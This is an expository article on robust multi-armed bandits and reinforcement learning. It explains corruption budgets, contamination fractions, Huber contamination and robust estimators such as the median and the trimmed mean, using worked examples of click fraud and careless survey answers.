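# Corruption Budgets and Contamination Fractions in Bandits and Reinforcement Learning

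## Learning from rewards that someone may have changed

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An algorithm, usually called the learner, has K possible actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm, receives a numerical reward for that arm and learns nothing about the others. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Reinforcement learning extends the model to problems where an action also affects the situation the learner faces next.

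The standard theory of bandits and reinforcement learning assumes that the learner sees genuine rewards. Newer work lets an adversary alter some of the data. If the adversary could alter all of it, the learner could learn nothing, so every result in this literature assumes some limit on the tampering. Two common limits are a corruption budget C, which caps the total change to the rewards over all rounds, and a contamination fraction ε, which caps the share of samples that may be false.

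### Arms, gaps and regret

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic model. Each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and each pull of the arm draws independently from it. The learner does not know the distribution's average, which is called the arm's true mean. When a news site chooses which headline to show, the arms are the headlines, the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, and the true mean is the probability of a click. In a medical trial, the application that first motivated the field, the arms are treatments and the reward measures how well the patient does.

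The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the difference between the best true mean and the true mean of that arm. Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not playing the best arm in every round:

R(T) = μ\*·T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)),

where μ\* is the best true mean and a_t is the arm played in round t. Each pull of an arm adds that arm's gap to the regret. Suppose one headline attracts clicks from 30% of visitors and another from 20%. The gap is 0.1, and a site that shows the worse headline to a million visitors has a regret of 100,000 clicks.

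To avoid this, the learner has to try both headlines, but each trial of the worse one lowers its expected total reward. Successive elimination, also called active arm elimination, uses confidence intervals to decide when to stop trying an arm. After n pulls of an arm, the average observed reward lies within √(2 log T / n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The algorithm pulls all surviving arms in turn and computes this interval for each. It permanently drops an arm once that arm's entire interval lies below another arm's interval.

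As long as two intervals overlap, the gap Δ between the arms is at most four times the radius √(2 log T / n), so a bad arm survives for at most about 32 log T / Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes regret of order log T / Δ. In the headline example, the site shows the worse headline at most about 44,000 times in a million visits and loses at most about 4,400 clicks.

UCB1, the best-known upper-confidence-bound algorithm, never drops an arm. In each round it plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. That end can be high because the arm has given high rewards or because the learner has rarely tried it. Its regret is of the same order. These bounds grow without limit as the gap shrinks, but each pull of an arm with a tiny gap adds little regret. Slivkins balances these two effects to get a bound of order √(KT log T) that holds for any true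 means. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT) on every problem.

### Click fraud and careless answers

Regret of order log T is possible only because the algorithm decides early which arms to favour. In the example, it decides whether to drop a headline using less than a tenth of the visits, which makes it easy to sabotage. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an adversary who corrupts only the first rounds, a number of order log T, can make active arm elimination discard the best arm. The algorithm never pulls that arm again, so it cannot correct the error. It then loses at least the smallest gap in every round, and its regret grows linearly in T. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms have a similar weakness even though they keep every arm. According to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026),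 once the total corruption exceeds a logarithmic order in T, an adversary can bias the observed averages so that the learner keeps favouring bad arms, again with regret linear in T.

Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud as their leading example. An advertising platform chooses an ad for each page view and earns money when the user clicks. A bot can repeatedly run searches that trigger a particular ad and never click on it. The ad then appears to have a very low click rate, so the algorithm stops showing it and shows a competitor's ad instead. Fake restaurant reviews work in much the same way. Ratings can also be distorted without malice. Building work next door can lower a restaurant's ratings for a few months, and a learner that takes those months as typical will misjudge the restaurant.

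In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Niss and Tewari (2019) are concerned with human carelessness, particularly in education, where rewards often come directly from people's opinions. They cite an experiment in which a bandit algorithm chose among student-written explanations of mathematics problems, using ratings from 1 to 10 by 150 participants on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The explanations it chose helped later participants solve problems, but studies of MTurk report that between 2% and 30% of participants give low-quality responses, even after screening for fraud. For surveys in general, the reported range of careless answers is 1% to 30%, most typically 8% to 12%. Careless answers are also generally not a random sample, so they may not cancel out. Some of Niss and Tewari's other examples involve no human raters, such as an activity monitor that records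 vigorous movement as running in place.

Tampering also makes the word "regret" ambiguous. Clean regret measures the loss by the true means, as in the formula above, and is what "regret" means here without a qualifier. Some papers, including that of Lykouris and colleagues, instead add up the rewards that the learner observed, including false ones. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use clean regret and say that the observed version is arguably the wrong measure for click fraud or fake reviews, where nobody wants to do well on the fake part of the data. They illustrate the difference with two arms that always pay 0 and 1, and an adversary who swaps the two rewards in each round with probability one half. The arms then look identical. An algorithm built for fully adversarial rewards still has observed regret of order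 √T, but no algorithm can tell which arm is truly better, so clean regret can grow in proportion to T. A total change of C moves the best arm's sum and the learner's sum by at most C each, so apart from random fluctuation the two measures differ by at most order C.

### Three tasks

Keeping regret low while learning is the online task, and it suits a platform that earns or loses money in every round. Other users of bandit algorithms care only about the answer at the end. A company that tests several versions of a product wants to know which is best, and does not much mind how the versions performed during the test. This is best-arm identification, and it comes in two forms. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, define them side by side. In the fixed-confidence form the learner receives a permitted failure rate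 δ, pulls arms for as long as it needs, and stops when it can name an arm that is wrong with probability at most δ. The aim is to stop early. In the fixed-budget form the number of pulls is set in advance and the aim is to make a wrong answer as unlikely as possible. (This "budget" is a number of pulls and has nothing to do with the corruption budget C.)

A fixed-confidence algorithm can solve the fixed-budget problem. The user chooses δ so that the algorithm would normally stop within the permitted number of pulls, runs it, and names an arbitrary arm if it has not stopped by then. The algorithm errs with probability at most δ and overruns with probability at most δ, so the answer is wrong with probability at most 2δ. The right δ depends on the unknown gaps, so Balagopalan and colleagues run the algorithm in stages with different values of δ, which weakens the guarantee by logarithmic factors.

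The two forms differ at a finer scale. For fixed confidence, a single algorithm reaches the best possible expected number of pulls on every problem as δ shrinks. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that no algorithm can match the corresponding benchmark on every problem when the number of pulls is fixed and there are three or more arms. The result holds for a broad class of reward distributions that includes the normal with known variance. The benchmark is the best fixed division of pulls among the arms, chosen with knowledge of the true means. Every algorithm has some problem on which its error probability falls more slowly than the benchmark's, by a factor of at least 1 + log(K)/8 in the exponent, where K is the number of arms.

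The third task usually involves sequential decisions, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process. In the episodic form, each episode lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. A policy gives an action for every state and step. Its value is the expected total reward over an episode, and regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best policy's value and the value of the policy used. A bandit is the special case with one state and H = 1. When there are too many states to list in a table, theorists often assume linear structure. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a known map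 turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, called features, and that the expected reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in those features. The learner then has regret of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors, over T steps in total, regardless of the number of states. A table is the case in which d equals the number of states times the number of actions. In a Markov decision process, an adversary may be able to falsify the recorded next state as well as the reward.

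Offline reinforcement learning is the task of finding a good policy from data that someone else has already collected. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names health care, education and robotics as possible uses. The approach is most appealing where experiments are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, hold many records of treatments and outcomes, but few would let an algorithm try out treatments to learn. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the drawback: the learner cannot find out what would have followed from an action that is not in the records. It also cannot repeat an action to check a suspicious reward, as an online learner can. Theorists therefore judge an offline learner by suboptimality, the value lost by the policy it returns compared with the best policy or some other named comparator. They also need an assumption about coverage,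 which is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

### A total or a rate

The examples of tampering do not all call for the same kind of limit. If a fraudster pays for 1,000 fake page views, those views are a tenth of the data in a campaign of 10,000 views, but only one view in 10,000 in a campaign of ten million. A cap on the total describes this case well, because the number of fake views stays fixed as the campaign grows. With careless survey answers, the rate stays fixed instead. If one respondent in ten is careless, a survey of 150 people has about 15 bad answers and a survey of 15,000 has about 1,500.

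A cap on total change limits the sum of how far the adversary moves each reward, so many small alterations can use up as much of it as a few large ones. A cap on the share of false samples counts every alteration equally and can leave its size unlimited. This second cap suits broken sensors, or the outliers in financial data that *CRIMED* (2023) mentions as a motivation for studying unbounded corruption, because a single wild value could use up any reasonable cap on total change.

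Researchers' motivating examples do not always match their formal limits on corruption. Lykouris and colleagues introduce their model with cases where a small fraction of the input is corrupt, but state their guarantees in terms of the total corruption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also start from threats such as fake reviews, but they let the adversary rewrite a fraction ε of the records. Whether the harm from tampering is better limited by a total or by a rate depends partly on who is tampering, and partly on whether the learner has to earn reward in every round, name the best arm at the end, or work with a finished dataset.

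## A limit on the total amount of change

The definition of the corruption budget C comes from Lykouris and colleagues.

### The corruption budget

In their model, the environment begins each round by drawing a true reward between 0 and 1 for every arm. The adversary sees these rewards, the history of earlier rounds and the probabilities with which the learner will choose each arm. It can replace any of the rewards with another number between 0 and 1. The learner then draws an arm and observes only that arm's reward, which may have been altered.

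Write r_t(a) for the true reward of arm a in round t, and r̃_t(a) for the reward after the adversary has acted. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm, and C limits the sum over all rounds:

max_a |r̃₁(a) − r₁(a)| + max_a |r̃₂(a) − r₂(a)| + … + max_a |r̃_T(a) − r_T(a)| ≤ C.

Suppose there are three arms, and in one round the adversary lowers the first arm's reward by 0.5, raises the second's by 0.2 and leaves the third's unchanged. The round uses 0.5 of the budget, even if the learner pulls the third arm and sees nothing false. But once the adversary has changed one arm's reward by 0.5, it can change every other arm's reward by up to 0.5 in the same round without using more of the budget.

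Taking the largest change over all arms suits an adversary that has to act before it knows which arm the learner will pull. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study an adversary that sees the pulled arm first, and they add up only the changes to pulled arms. The order of moves makes a large difference to the total. Consider an adversary that wants the best arm to look bad whenever the learner tries it. If it sees the pull first, it has to change the reward only in those rounds. A misled learner rarely tries the best arm, so against some algorithms the total change is only of order log T. If the adversary has to commit first and the learner chooses at random, the adversary must lower the best arm's reward in all T rounds.

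Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, describe another advantage of moving second. Many algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm, to make up for how rarely they try it. An adversary that waits until the learner draws an arm that had probability 1/100 can shift the estimate by 100 for each unit of corruption. In this literature, C can stand for either sum. Here it means the one that uses the largest change over all arms, which is still in use, for example in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026).

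### A cap on every run, or the amount that occurred

An adversary that follows one fixed strategy can change the rewards by a different total on each run, because the rewards are random and the learner may also choose at random. Lykouris and colleagues require this total to be at most C on every possible run, or "sample path". Gupta and colleagues set no cap in advance. They define C as the total that the adversary actually changed, which is a random variable. Their high-probability bound on regret depends on this realised total, and their bound on expected regret depends on its expected value. The learner cannot compute the realised total because it never sees the true rewards.

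Gupta and colleagues describe an adversary that swaps rewards of 0 and 1 with probability one half in each round. Each swap changes a reward by 1, so over the first 10,000 rounds the total change averages 5,000, but it exceeds 5,000 in about half of all runs. This strategy therefore satisfies a cap of 5,000 on the expected total but violates a path-wise cap of 5,000. To respect the path-wise cap, the adversary has to keep a running total and stop when it reaches 5,000.

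Having to stop at a limit C on the total change need not weaken an attack by much. A proof in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) uses an adversary that replaces true rewards of 1, which occur with probability p. Each replacement counts as one unit of change. The adversary plans to attack for few enough rounds that the expected total is at most C/4. With C = 100 and p = 0.05, it can attack for 500 rounds with an expected total of 25. By Markov's inequality, the total reaches C with probability at most 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4, the adversary never reaches its limit, and the learner does exactly what it would have done against an adversary with no limit.

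The distinction matters most for an algorithm that takes a bound on C as an input, because its guarantee covers only runs where the true total stays below that bound.

### Spending it early

The budget does not restrict when the adversary acts. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model in which corruption could never shrink the gap by more than a constant factor. That condition rules out almost all corruption early in learning, when an elimination algorithm is most vulnerable.

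The site tests the two headlines, with click rates of 30% and 20%, over a million visits, using the elimination rule with radius √(2 log T / n). It shows the headlines in turn, so the adversary knows which one comes next. The adversary records no click whenever the better headline appears and a click whenever the worse one does. After n showings of each, the recorded averages are 0 and 1, so the intervals separate as soon as the radius falls below 1/2. This happens once n exceeds 8 log T, which takes 111 showings of each headline.

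The site then drops the better headline for good after 222 visits. By that point the adversary has had to delete a click in about 30% of the showings of the better headline and invent one in about 80% of the showings of the worse one, a total change of about 122 units. It needs to make no more changes, and the site loses almost 100,000 clicks, compared with at most about 4,400 without the attack. In a campaign a thousand times longer, the attack takes 332 visits and about 183 units, and the site loses about 100 million clicks.

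The adversary can also achieve this by corrupting only the best arm. If the worse headline keeps its uncorrupted average of about 0.2, the intervals separate after about 2,760 showings of each headline, using about 830 units of corruption, which is still of order log T. Because the best arm is such an effective target, Lykouris and colleagues also give a version of their guarantee that keeps a separate total for each arm. The regret from a bad arm then depends only on the corruption of that arm and of the best arm. An algorithm that knows C can avoid the false elimination by widening each interval by C/n, but this adds some regret.

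### Many small changes

The adversary can also spread the budget over many small changes. In a construction from *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026), two actions have a gap of Δ, and the adversary moves them towards each other by just under Δ/2 in every round. Only the larger of the two changes counts against the budget, so closing almost the whole gap uses about Δ/2 per round. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, each action moves by 0.04875 and the remaining gap is 0.0025, too small to detect reliably in that many rounds. The total change is about 488, equivalent to changing a reward from 0 to 1 or back in 488 rounds. An adversary with a smaller budget can run the same scheme for fewer rounds.

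### Why the rewards have to be bounded

When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, corruption can change the reward by at most 1 per round, so the total change over T rounds cannot exceed T. Without such bounds, replacing a single sensor reading of 0.5 with 10,000 adds almost 10,000 to the total, about as much as changing the reward by 1 in each of 10,000 rounds. In general, an outlier of size M adds about M to the total.

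The total change C is a fair measure of the harm to an algorithm that relies on averages, because it moves the average of n rewards by at most C/n, however the adversary divides it up. One reading of 10,000 among 1,000 pulls shifts the average by about 10, which makes the average useless if the true means lie between 0 and 1. The median of the same 1,000 readings would hardly move, so C greatly overstates the harm to an algorithm that uses medians. *CRIMED* classes the budget models as bounded corruption because their regret guarantees grow in proportion to C, which makes them unsuitable for very large errors.

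If the learner knows the range of honest rewards, it can clip its observations, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. In Di and Gu's setting, honest observations lie between −2 and 2, so after clipping, no single change can move an observation by more than 4. Clipping does not reveal which observations are false, and it works less well when honest rewards are unbounded. *CRIMED* deals with normally distributed rewards, where any cut-off would also alter some honest ones.

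### Counting corrupted rounds instead

A budget can also count the rounds in which changes occur and ignore their size, so that a single outlier can't use it up. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) uses such a count budget for contextual bandits, where the learner sees information called the context, such as a visitor's location and the time of day, before it chooses an action. The adversary first names at most C rounds. It can choose both the context and the rewards of all actions in those rounds, and every other round is genuine.

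A count is convenient here because a change to a context has no obvious size in units of reward. It also suits the algorithm, which picks the reward function with the smallest total squared error on the recorded data. Rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so each false record can change that total by at most 1, whatever the adversary wrote in it, and C false records can change it by at most C.

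If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary that corrupts at most C rounds changes the rewards by at most C in total. A guarantee for a corruption budget of C therefore also covers an adversary with a count budget of C, provided that it alters only rewards. The reverse does not hold, since a total change of 10 could consist of 1,000 changes of 0.01. The two measures agree for clicks, because every alteration switches the reward between 0 and 1.

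Papers do not always distinguish the number of corrupted rounds from the total amount of change. Gupta and colleagues introduce C informally as a number of rounds before defining it as a sum. They return to the count when they discuss a form of regret that leaves out the corrupted rounds. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023) follows the model of Lykouris and colleagues but uses C for the number of rounds the adversary may corrupt.

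*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a knapsack bandit, in which each action earns a reward and uses up limited resources, such as money or stock. The adversary can falsify the records of both. The size of an attack is the change in recorded reward plus a weight times the largest change in any resource record. The weight converts resource use into the same unit as reward, and it is 2 in the simulation. Each attack lowers the recorded reward of one action by 0.20 and raises its recorded use of each of two resources by 0.10, so its size is 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.40 units. The simulation has 1,000 attacks in 20,000 rounds, which total 400 units under this measure and 1,000 under a count budget.

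Without attacks, and with no allowance for corruption, the algorithms lost 0.76% of the reward that the best plan would earn. With 1,000 attacks, an unprotected algorithm lost 2.01%, while one given the bound of 400 lost 1.33%. Most of that difference arose because supplying the bound also improved performance on clean data. The attacks added 1.25 percentage points to the unprotected algorithm's loss and 1.15 to the other's.

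In another experiment, with 40,000 rounds, the researchers made 1,200 attacks of 0.20 units each, a total of 240, and varied only what the attacks altered. False rewards increased the unprotected algorithm's loss by 0.07 percentage points, and false resource records increased it by 0.54. False resource records distort the algorithm's estimate of the resources an action consumes and change the resource prices that it uses in later decisions. They can also make it stop too early if a resource falsely appears to have run out.

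## A limit on the share of corrupted samples

Researchers use the contamination fraction ε in several models, which differ in how false samples arise and whether the adversary can choose which samples to falsify.

### A coin flip at each pull

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the oldest of these models in 1964. In Huber contamination, each sample comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution H with probability ε. The observed samples therefore follow the mixture

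(1 − ε)P + εH.

The learner knows neither P nor H, and H can be any distribution. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) applies the model to bandits. At each pull, a biased coin flip determines whether the learner sees a genuine or a false reward. Each arm has its own H, which can change from round to round.

The corruption need not come from an adversary. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) gives the example of a bee-keeper who tries different treatments against varroa mites and counts the dead mites by hand. If the weekly count followed a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 100, its standard deviation would be 10, but published counts for one treatment have a standard deviation above 200. Some of that spread may be natural and some may come from miscounting, and the two are hard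 to separate.

The number of false rewards in this model is random. After n pulls, its mean is εn and its standard deviation is √(ε(1 − ε)n). With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 pulls, the mean is 100 false rewards and the standard deviation is about 10.

Altschuler and colleagues distinguish three adversaries by what they know and control. An oblivious adversary fixes the false distributions in advance. A prescient adversary chooses the false values after seeing every true reward and every coin flip that decides whether a pull returns a false value, including future ones. A malicious adversary can also make the coin flip depend on the true reward, provided that each pull still returns a false value with overall probability ε.

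A malicious adversary can do much more damage with the same ε. For example, suppose a headline has a true click rate of 30% and ε = 0.1. If the coin flip is independent of the reward, the adversary can turn a random tenth of the records into non-clicks, which lowers the recorded rate to 27%. A malicious adversary can choose to falsify only visits that ended in a click, which lowers the rate to 20%.

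### A cap for each arm at every moment

Niss and Tewari require that, at every moment, at most a share ε of the rewards observed so far from each arm be false. Their adversary chooses which rewards to falsify, rather than leaving this to a coin flip, and can report any number in their place. It knows all past and future rewards and sees which arm the learner has picked.

With ε = 0.01, the first 99 pulls of every arm are clean, because one false reward among 99 would exceed 1%. The adversary can falsify one reward at the 100th pull and a second no earlier than the 200th. The cap rules out the early attack on the news site, in which the adversary altered about 122 of the first 222 records. The site shows each headline 111 times in those visits, so the cap would allow only one false record per headline. Under Huber contamination with the same ε, the first 99 pulls of an arm are all clean only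 37% of the time.

However, the adversary can save its corruptions for later. After 10,000 clean pulls of an arm, it can falsify the next 101 in a row, which independent coin flips would practically never do. So neither model is a special case of the other. Niss and Tewari's simulations choose which samples to corrupt by coin flips, which sometimes exceeds the cap, and their algorithms still outperform several standard ones in some of these tests.

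### Rewriting a finished dataset

Zhang and colleagues use replacement contamination for offline reinforcement learning. The adversary inspects a finished dataset of N records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It then replaces any εN of the records with its own.

The limit applies to the dataset as a whole, not to each action separately. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, the adversary can rewrite 100 records. If only 100 records concern a rare treatment, it can rewrite all of them. The lower bounds for datasets are based on this possibility.

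Zhang and colleagues call this kind of contamination Huber's model, but many statisticians distinguish the two. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) contrasts Huber's random mixture with a model in which an adversary sees the clean sample and then chooses which points to replace. The replacement model has become standard in recent work on high-dimensional statistics. *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (2025) uses an intermediate version in which the false observations come from a contaminating distribution, as in Huber's model, but their number is fixed.

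In a large sample, it matters little whether the number of false samples is fixed or random, because the random share settles close to ε. The adversary's ability to choose which samples to falsify matters at any sample size, because the adversary can then remove the most informative genuine samples. Under Huber contamination, the genuine samples that remain are still a fair sample from P.

### When two arms look the same

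With a constant ε, some error in estimating an arm's rewards remains even if the learner has infinitely many samples. This error is called the arm's unavoidable bias. Altschuler and colleagues illustrate it with an arm whose true rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can place false rewards just outside both ends, so that the observed rewards are spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. The learner would observe the same spread if the true rewards filled any other stretch of length 2 inside that range and false rewards filled the rest. The centre of the true rewards could therefore be anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11, however many samples the learner collects.

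The general rule uses the total variation distance, written TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Under Huber contamination, an adversary can make two true distributions P₀ and P₁ produce identical observations exactly when

TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

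To see why the distance cannot be larger, suppose that the two mixtures are equal:

(1 − ε)P₀ + εH₀ = (1 − ε)P₁ + εH₁.

Rearranging gives (1 − ε)(P₀ − P₁) = ε(H₁ − H₀), so (1 − ε) times the distance between P₀ and P₁ equals ε times the distance between H₀ and H₁. The distance between H₀ and H₁ is at most 1, which gives the limit.

Conversely, if (1 − ε)·TV(P₀, P₁) is at most ε, the adversary can always make the two corrupted distributions identical. It uses H₀ to add the missing probability wherever P₁ gives more than P₀, and H₁ wherever P₀ gives more. Each addition takes a total probability of (1 − ε)·TV(P₀, P₁), and the adversary fills the rest of ε with the same false values in both cases.

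*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this condition to prove a general lower bound on estimation error. No estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than the largest difference between two parameter values whose distributions lie within ε/(1 − ε) of each other. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) applies the result to a location parameter, which sets where a distribution is centred, and finds that the error is at least of order 1/√n + ε.

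For rewards of 0 or 1, the total variation distance between two arms is simply their gap. An adversary can therefore make two such arms look identical when Δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε). The two headlines, with click rates of 30% and 20%, reach this point at ε = 1/11. In a random one in eleven visits, the adversary records no click for the better headline and a click for the worse one. The recorded rates are then

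(10/11) × 0.3 = 3/11 and (10/11) × 0.2 + 1/11 = 3/11.

Both headlines appear to attract clicks from 27.3% of visitors, however long the campaign runs. A site that knows ε can infer only that each true rate lies between 20% and 30%. Its safest estimate is 25%, which could be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. In general, the unavoidable bias of an arm in this situation is ε/(2(1 − ε)), half the gap that the adversary can hide. Subtracting both arms' biases from the true gap leaves the effective gap, which determines how hard it is to find the best arm.

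The adversary has to treat the two headlines differently to hide the gap completely. If bots clicked half the time on whichever headline they saw, the recorded rates would be 31.8% and 22.7%, still in the right order. Altschuler and colleagues make a similar point about medians. Contamination that is the same for every arm cannot reverse the order of the medians, although it may produce ties.

An adversary that chooses which rewards to falsify can hide a gap of up to 2ε, because it can move each arm's distribution toward the other's by a total variation distance of ε. With ε = 0.05, it can make the two headlines look the same by erasing clicks on one until its click rate falls to 25% and adding clicks to the other until its rate rises to 25%. At ε = 1/2, both 2ε and ε/(1 − ε) equal 1, so under either model the adversary can make any two distributions look the same. Papers therefore assume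 that ε is below 1/2.

Basu and colleagues give a threshold that looks different. They consider two arms that pay 0 or 1, with probabilities of a 1 that add up to 1, such as 45% and 55%. They find that the adversary can make these arms identical when

Δ ≤ 2σε/√(1 − 2ε),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, the same for both arms. But the gap determines σ for such a pair, because σ² = (1 − Δ²)/4. Substituting this and squaring gives Δ²(1 − 2ε) ≤ (1 − Δ²)ε², which simplifies to Δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε). The two conditions are therefore the same. At ε = 0.1, both give a gap of 0.111.

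Their proof gives the same value in another way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the contaminated arms, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. The divergence is the product of Δ(1 − ε) − ε and a logarithm, and both factors are zero at Δ = ε/(1 − ε). Elsewhere, Basu and colleagues write the remaining gap as Δ(1 − ε) − 2σε. For this pair, that expression is only approximate, but it is close when the gap is small because 2σ is then just below 1.

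### How the bias depends on the true rewards

The unavoidable bias also depends on what the learner knows about the genuine rewards. Suppose they are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide a difference of about 0.28σ between two means, so the bias for each arm is half that, about 0.14σ. For small ε, the bias is about 1.25σε.

The bias can be much larger if the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, while another gives 10σ with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. Their means differ by 0.1σ, but the total variation distance between them is only 0.01, so at ε = 0.01 the learner cannot tell whether the occasional large rewards are genuine. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, corruption at the same ε could hide a difference of only about 0.025σ. In general,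 a bound on the standard deviation alone leaves a bias of order σ√ε, rather than the σε for normal rewards.

Without a bound on the spread, the rare reward could be any size, and so could the hidden difference in means. Altschuler and colleagues assume no such bound, so their learner looks for the arm with the highest median instead of the highest mean.

The sample size determines whether contamination or random variation is the larger problem. With n normal rewards, random variation causes an error of about σ/√n in the average. Contamination adds an error of order σε, so the two errors are similar in size when ε is about 1/√n, which means about √n false samples, or 100 in a sample of 10,000. The bias never goes away if the number of false samples grows in proportion to n, but if that number grows more slowly, a good enough estimator still converges to the truth, as *Robust Covariance and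 Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* points out for most of the problems it studies.

### Why outliers ruin the mean but not the median

These limits apply to the best possible estimator, and the ordinary average can do far worse. If every false reward equals M, Huber contamination moves the average by ε(M − μ), where μ is the true mean. The adversary can make this shift arbitrarily large by increasing M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as clicks do, the shift cannot exceed ε, so the average remains usable.

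Even when samples have a bounded range, corruption can move their average too far for it to be useful. Altschuler and colleagues imagine a researcher who surveys academics to find out which kind of department pays best. Some respondents hide their salaries, some convert currencies wrongly and some give a yearly figure instead of a monthly one. If true salaries range from zero to a million dollars, falsifying a tenth of the answers could move the average by about 100,000 dollars, which may well be more than the differences between departments.

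The median moves much less. If the adversary makes every false answer enormous, the half of all answers below the observed median are all genuine. Genuine answers make up a share 1 − ε of the total, so the observed median is the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the true salaries. At ε = 0.1, that is the 55.6th percentile. If the false answers are all zero instead, the median falls to the 44.4th percentile.

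If salaries are roughly bell-shaped around 100,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 20,000, the median moves by at most about 2,800 dollars. False answers of a billion dollars move it no further than false answers of a million. A malicious adversary can move the median further, by about 5,100 dollars to the 60th percentile, if it falsifies only answers from the lower half. A prescient adversary gains nothing over an oblivious one, because the worst either can do is put every false answer on the same side.

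With a finite number of answers, random variation adds to the shift. For oblivious and prescient adversaries, Altschuler and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed median lies within

ε/(2(1 − ε)) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

of the true median, measured in quantiles, once n is large enough. With 10,000 answers and δ = 0.05, the second term is 2.7 percentile points, compared with 5.6 from contamination at ε = 0.1. Only the second term shrinks as the survey grows.

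How far this is in dollars depends on how closely salaries cluster around the median. The median is also useless for some problems. For example, both headlines have a median of 0, since most visitors do not click on either. If rewards are skewed, the arm with the highest median may not have the highest mean.

### Trimming and Huber's estimator

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It removes the smallest fraction α and the largest fraction α of the observations and averages the rest. For the ratings 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 1,000, the ordinary mean is 105.4. With α = 0.1, trimming removes the 4 and the 1,000, and the mean of the other eight ratings is 6.25.

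If α is at least ε, the trimming removes at least as many values from each end as there are false ones. A false value can survive only if it has genuine values on both sides, so it cannot be wildly wrong. Niss and Tewari prove an error bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with a comparable scale σ. If ε ≤ α < 1/2, the trimmed mean of n observations differs from the true mean by at most

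(σ/(1 − 2α)) · (√(4 log t / n) + 4α√(6 log t))

with probability at least 1 − 4/t², for any t ≥ n. The first term is the usual random variation and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from contamination and does not shrink. With α = 0.01 and n = t = 10,000, the first term contributes 0.06σ and the second 0.30σ.

The second term even grows slowly with t, because the proof allows for surviving false values as extreme as the largest genuine one. A sharper analysis avoids this growth. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) gives a version of the trimmed mean whose contamination error is of order ε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data. No estimator can improve on this order for all sub-Gaussian distributions when an adversary picks which samples to corrupt. For normal data under Huber contamination, the best possible order is ε. The trimmed mean also works for heavy-tailed data, where large genuine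 values are common. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) reports that it can match the accuracy expected of sub-Gaussian data as long as the true distribution has a finite variance.

Trimming equally from both ends is wasteful if the false values all lie on one side. Niss and Tewari therefore also study the shorth mean, which averages the observations in the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of them. It keeps more of the data and may do better when the false values are not extreme. But it takes more computation, and the contamination term in its guarantee is larger, by a factor of about 1.5 at α = 0.01.

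Huber's estimator, which Basu and colleagues use, keeps every observation but limits how much each one can influence the estimate. The ordinary average is the value at which the total distance to the observations above it equals the total distance to those below it. Huber's estimator makes the same totals equal after capping each distance at a threshold β. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a very small one gives the median.

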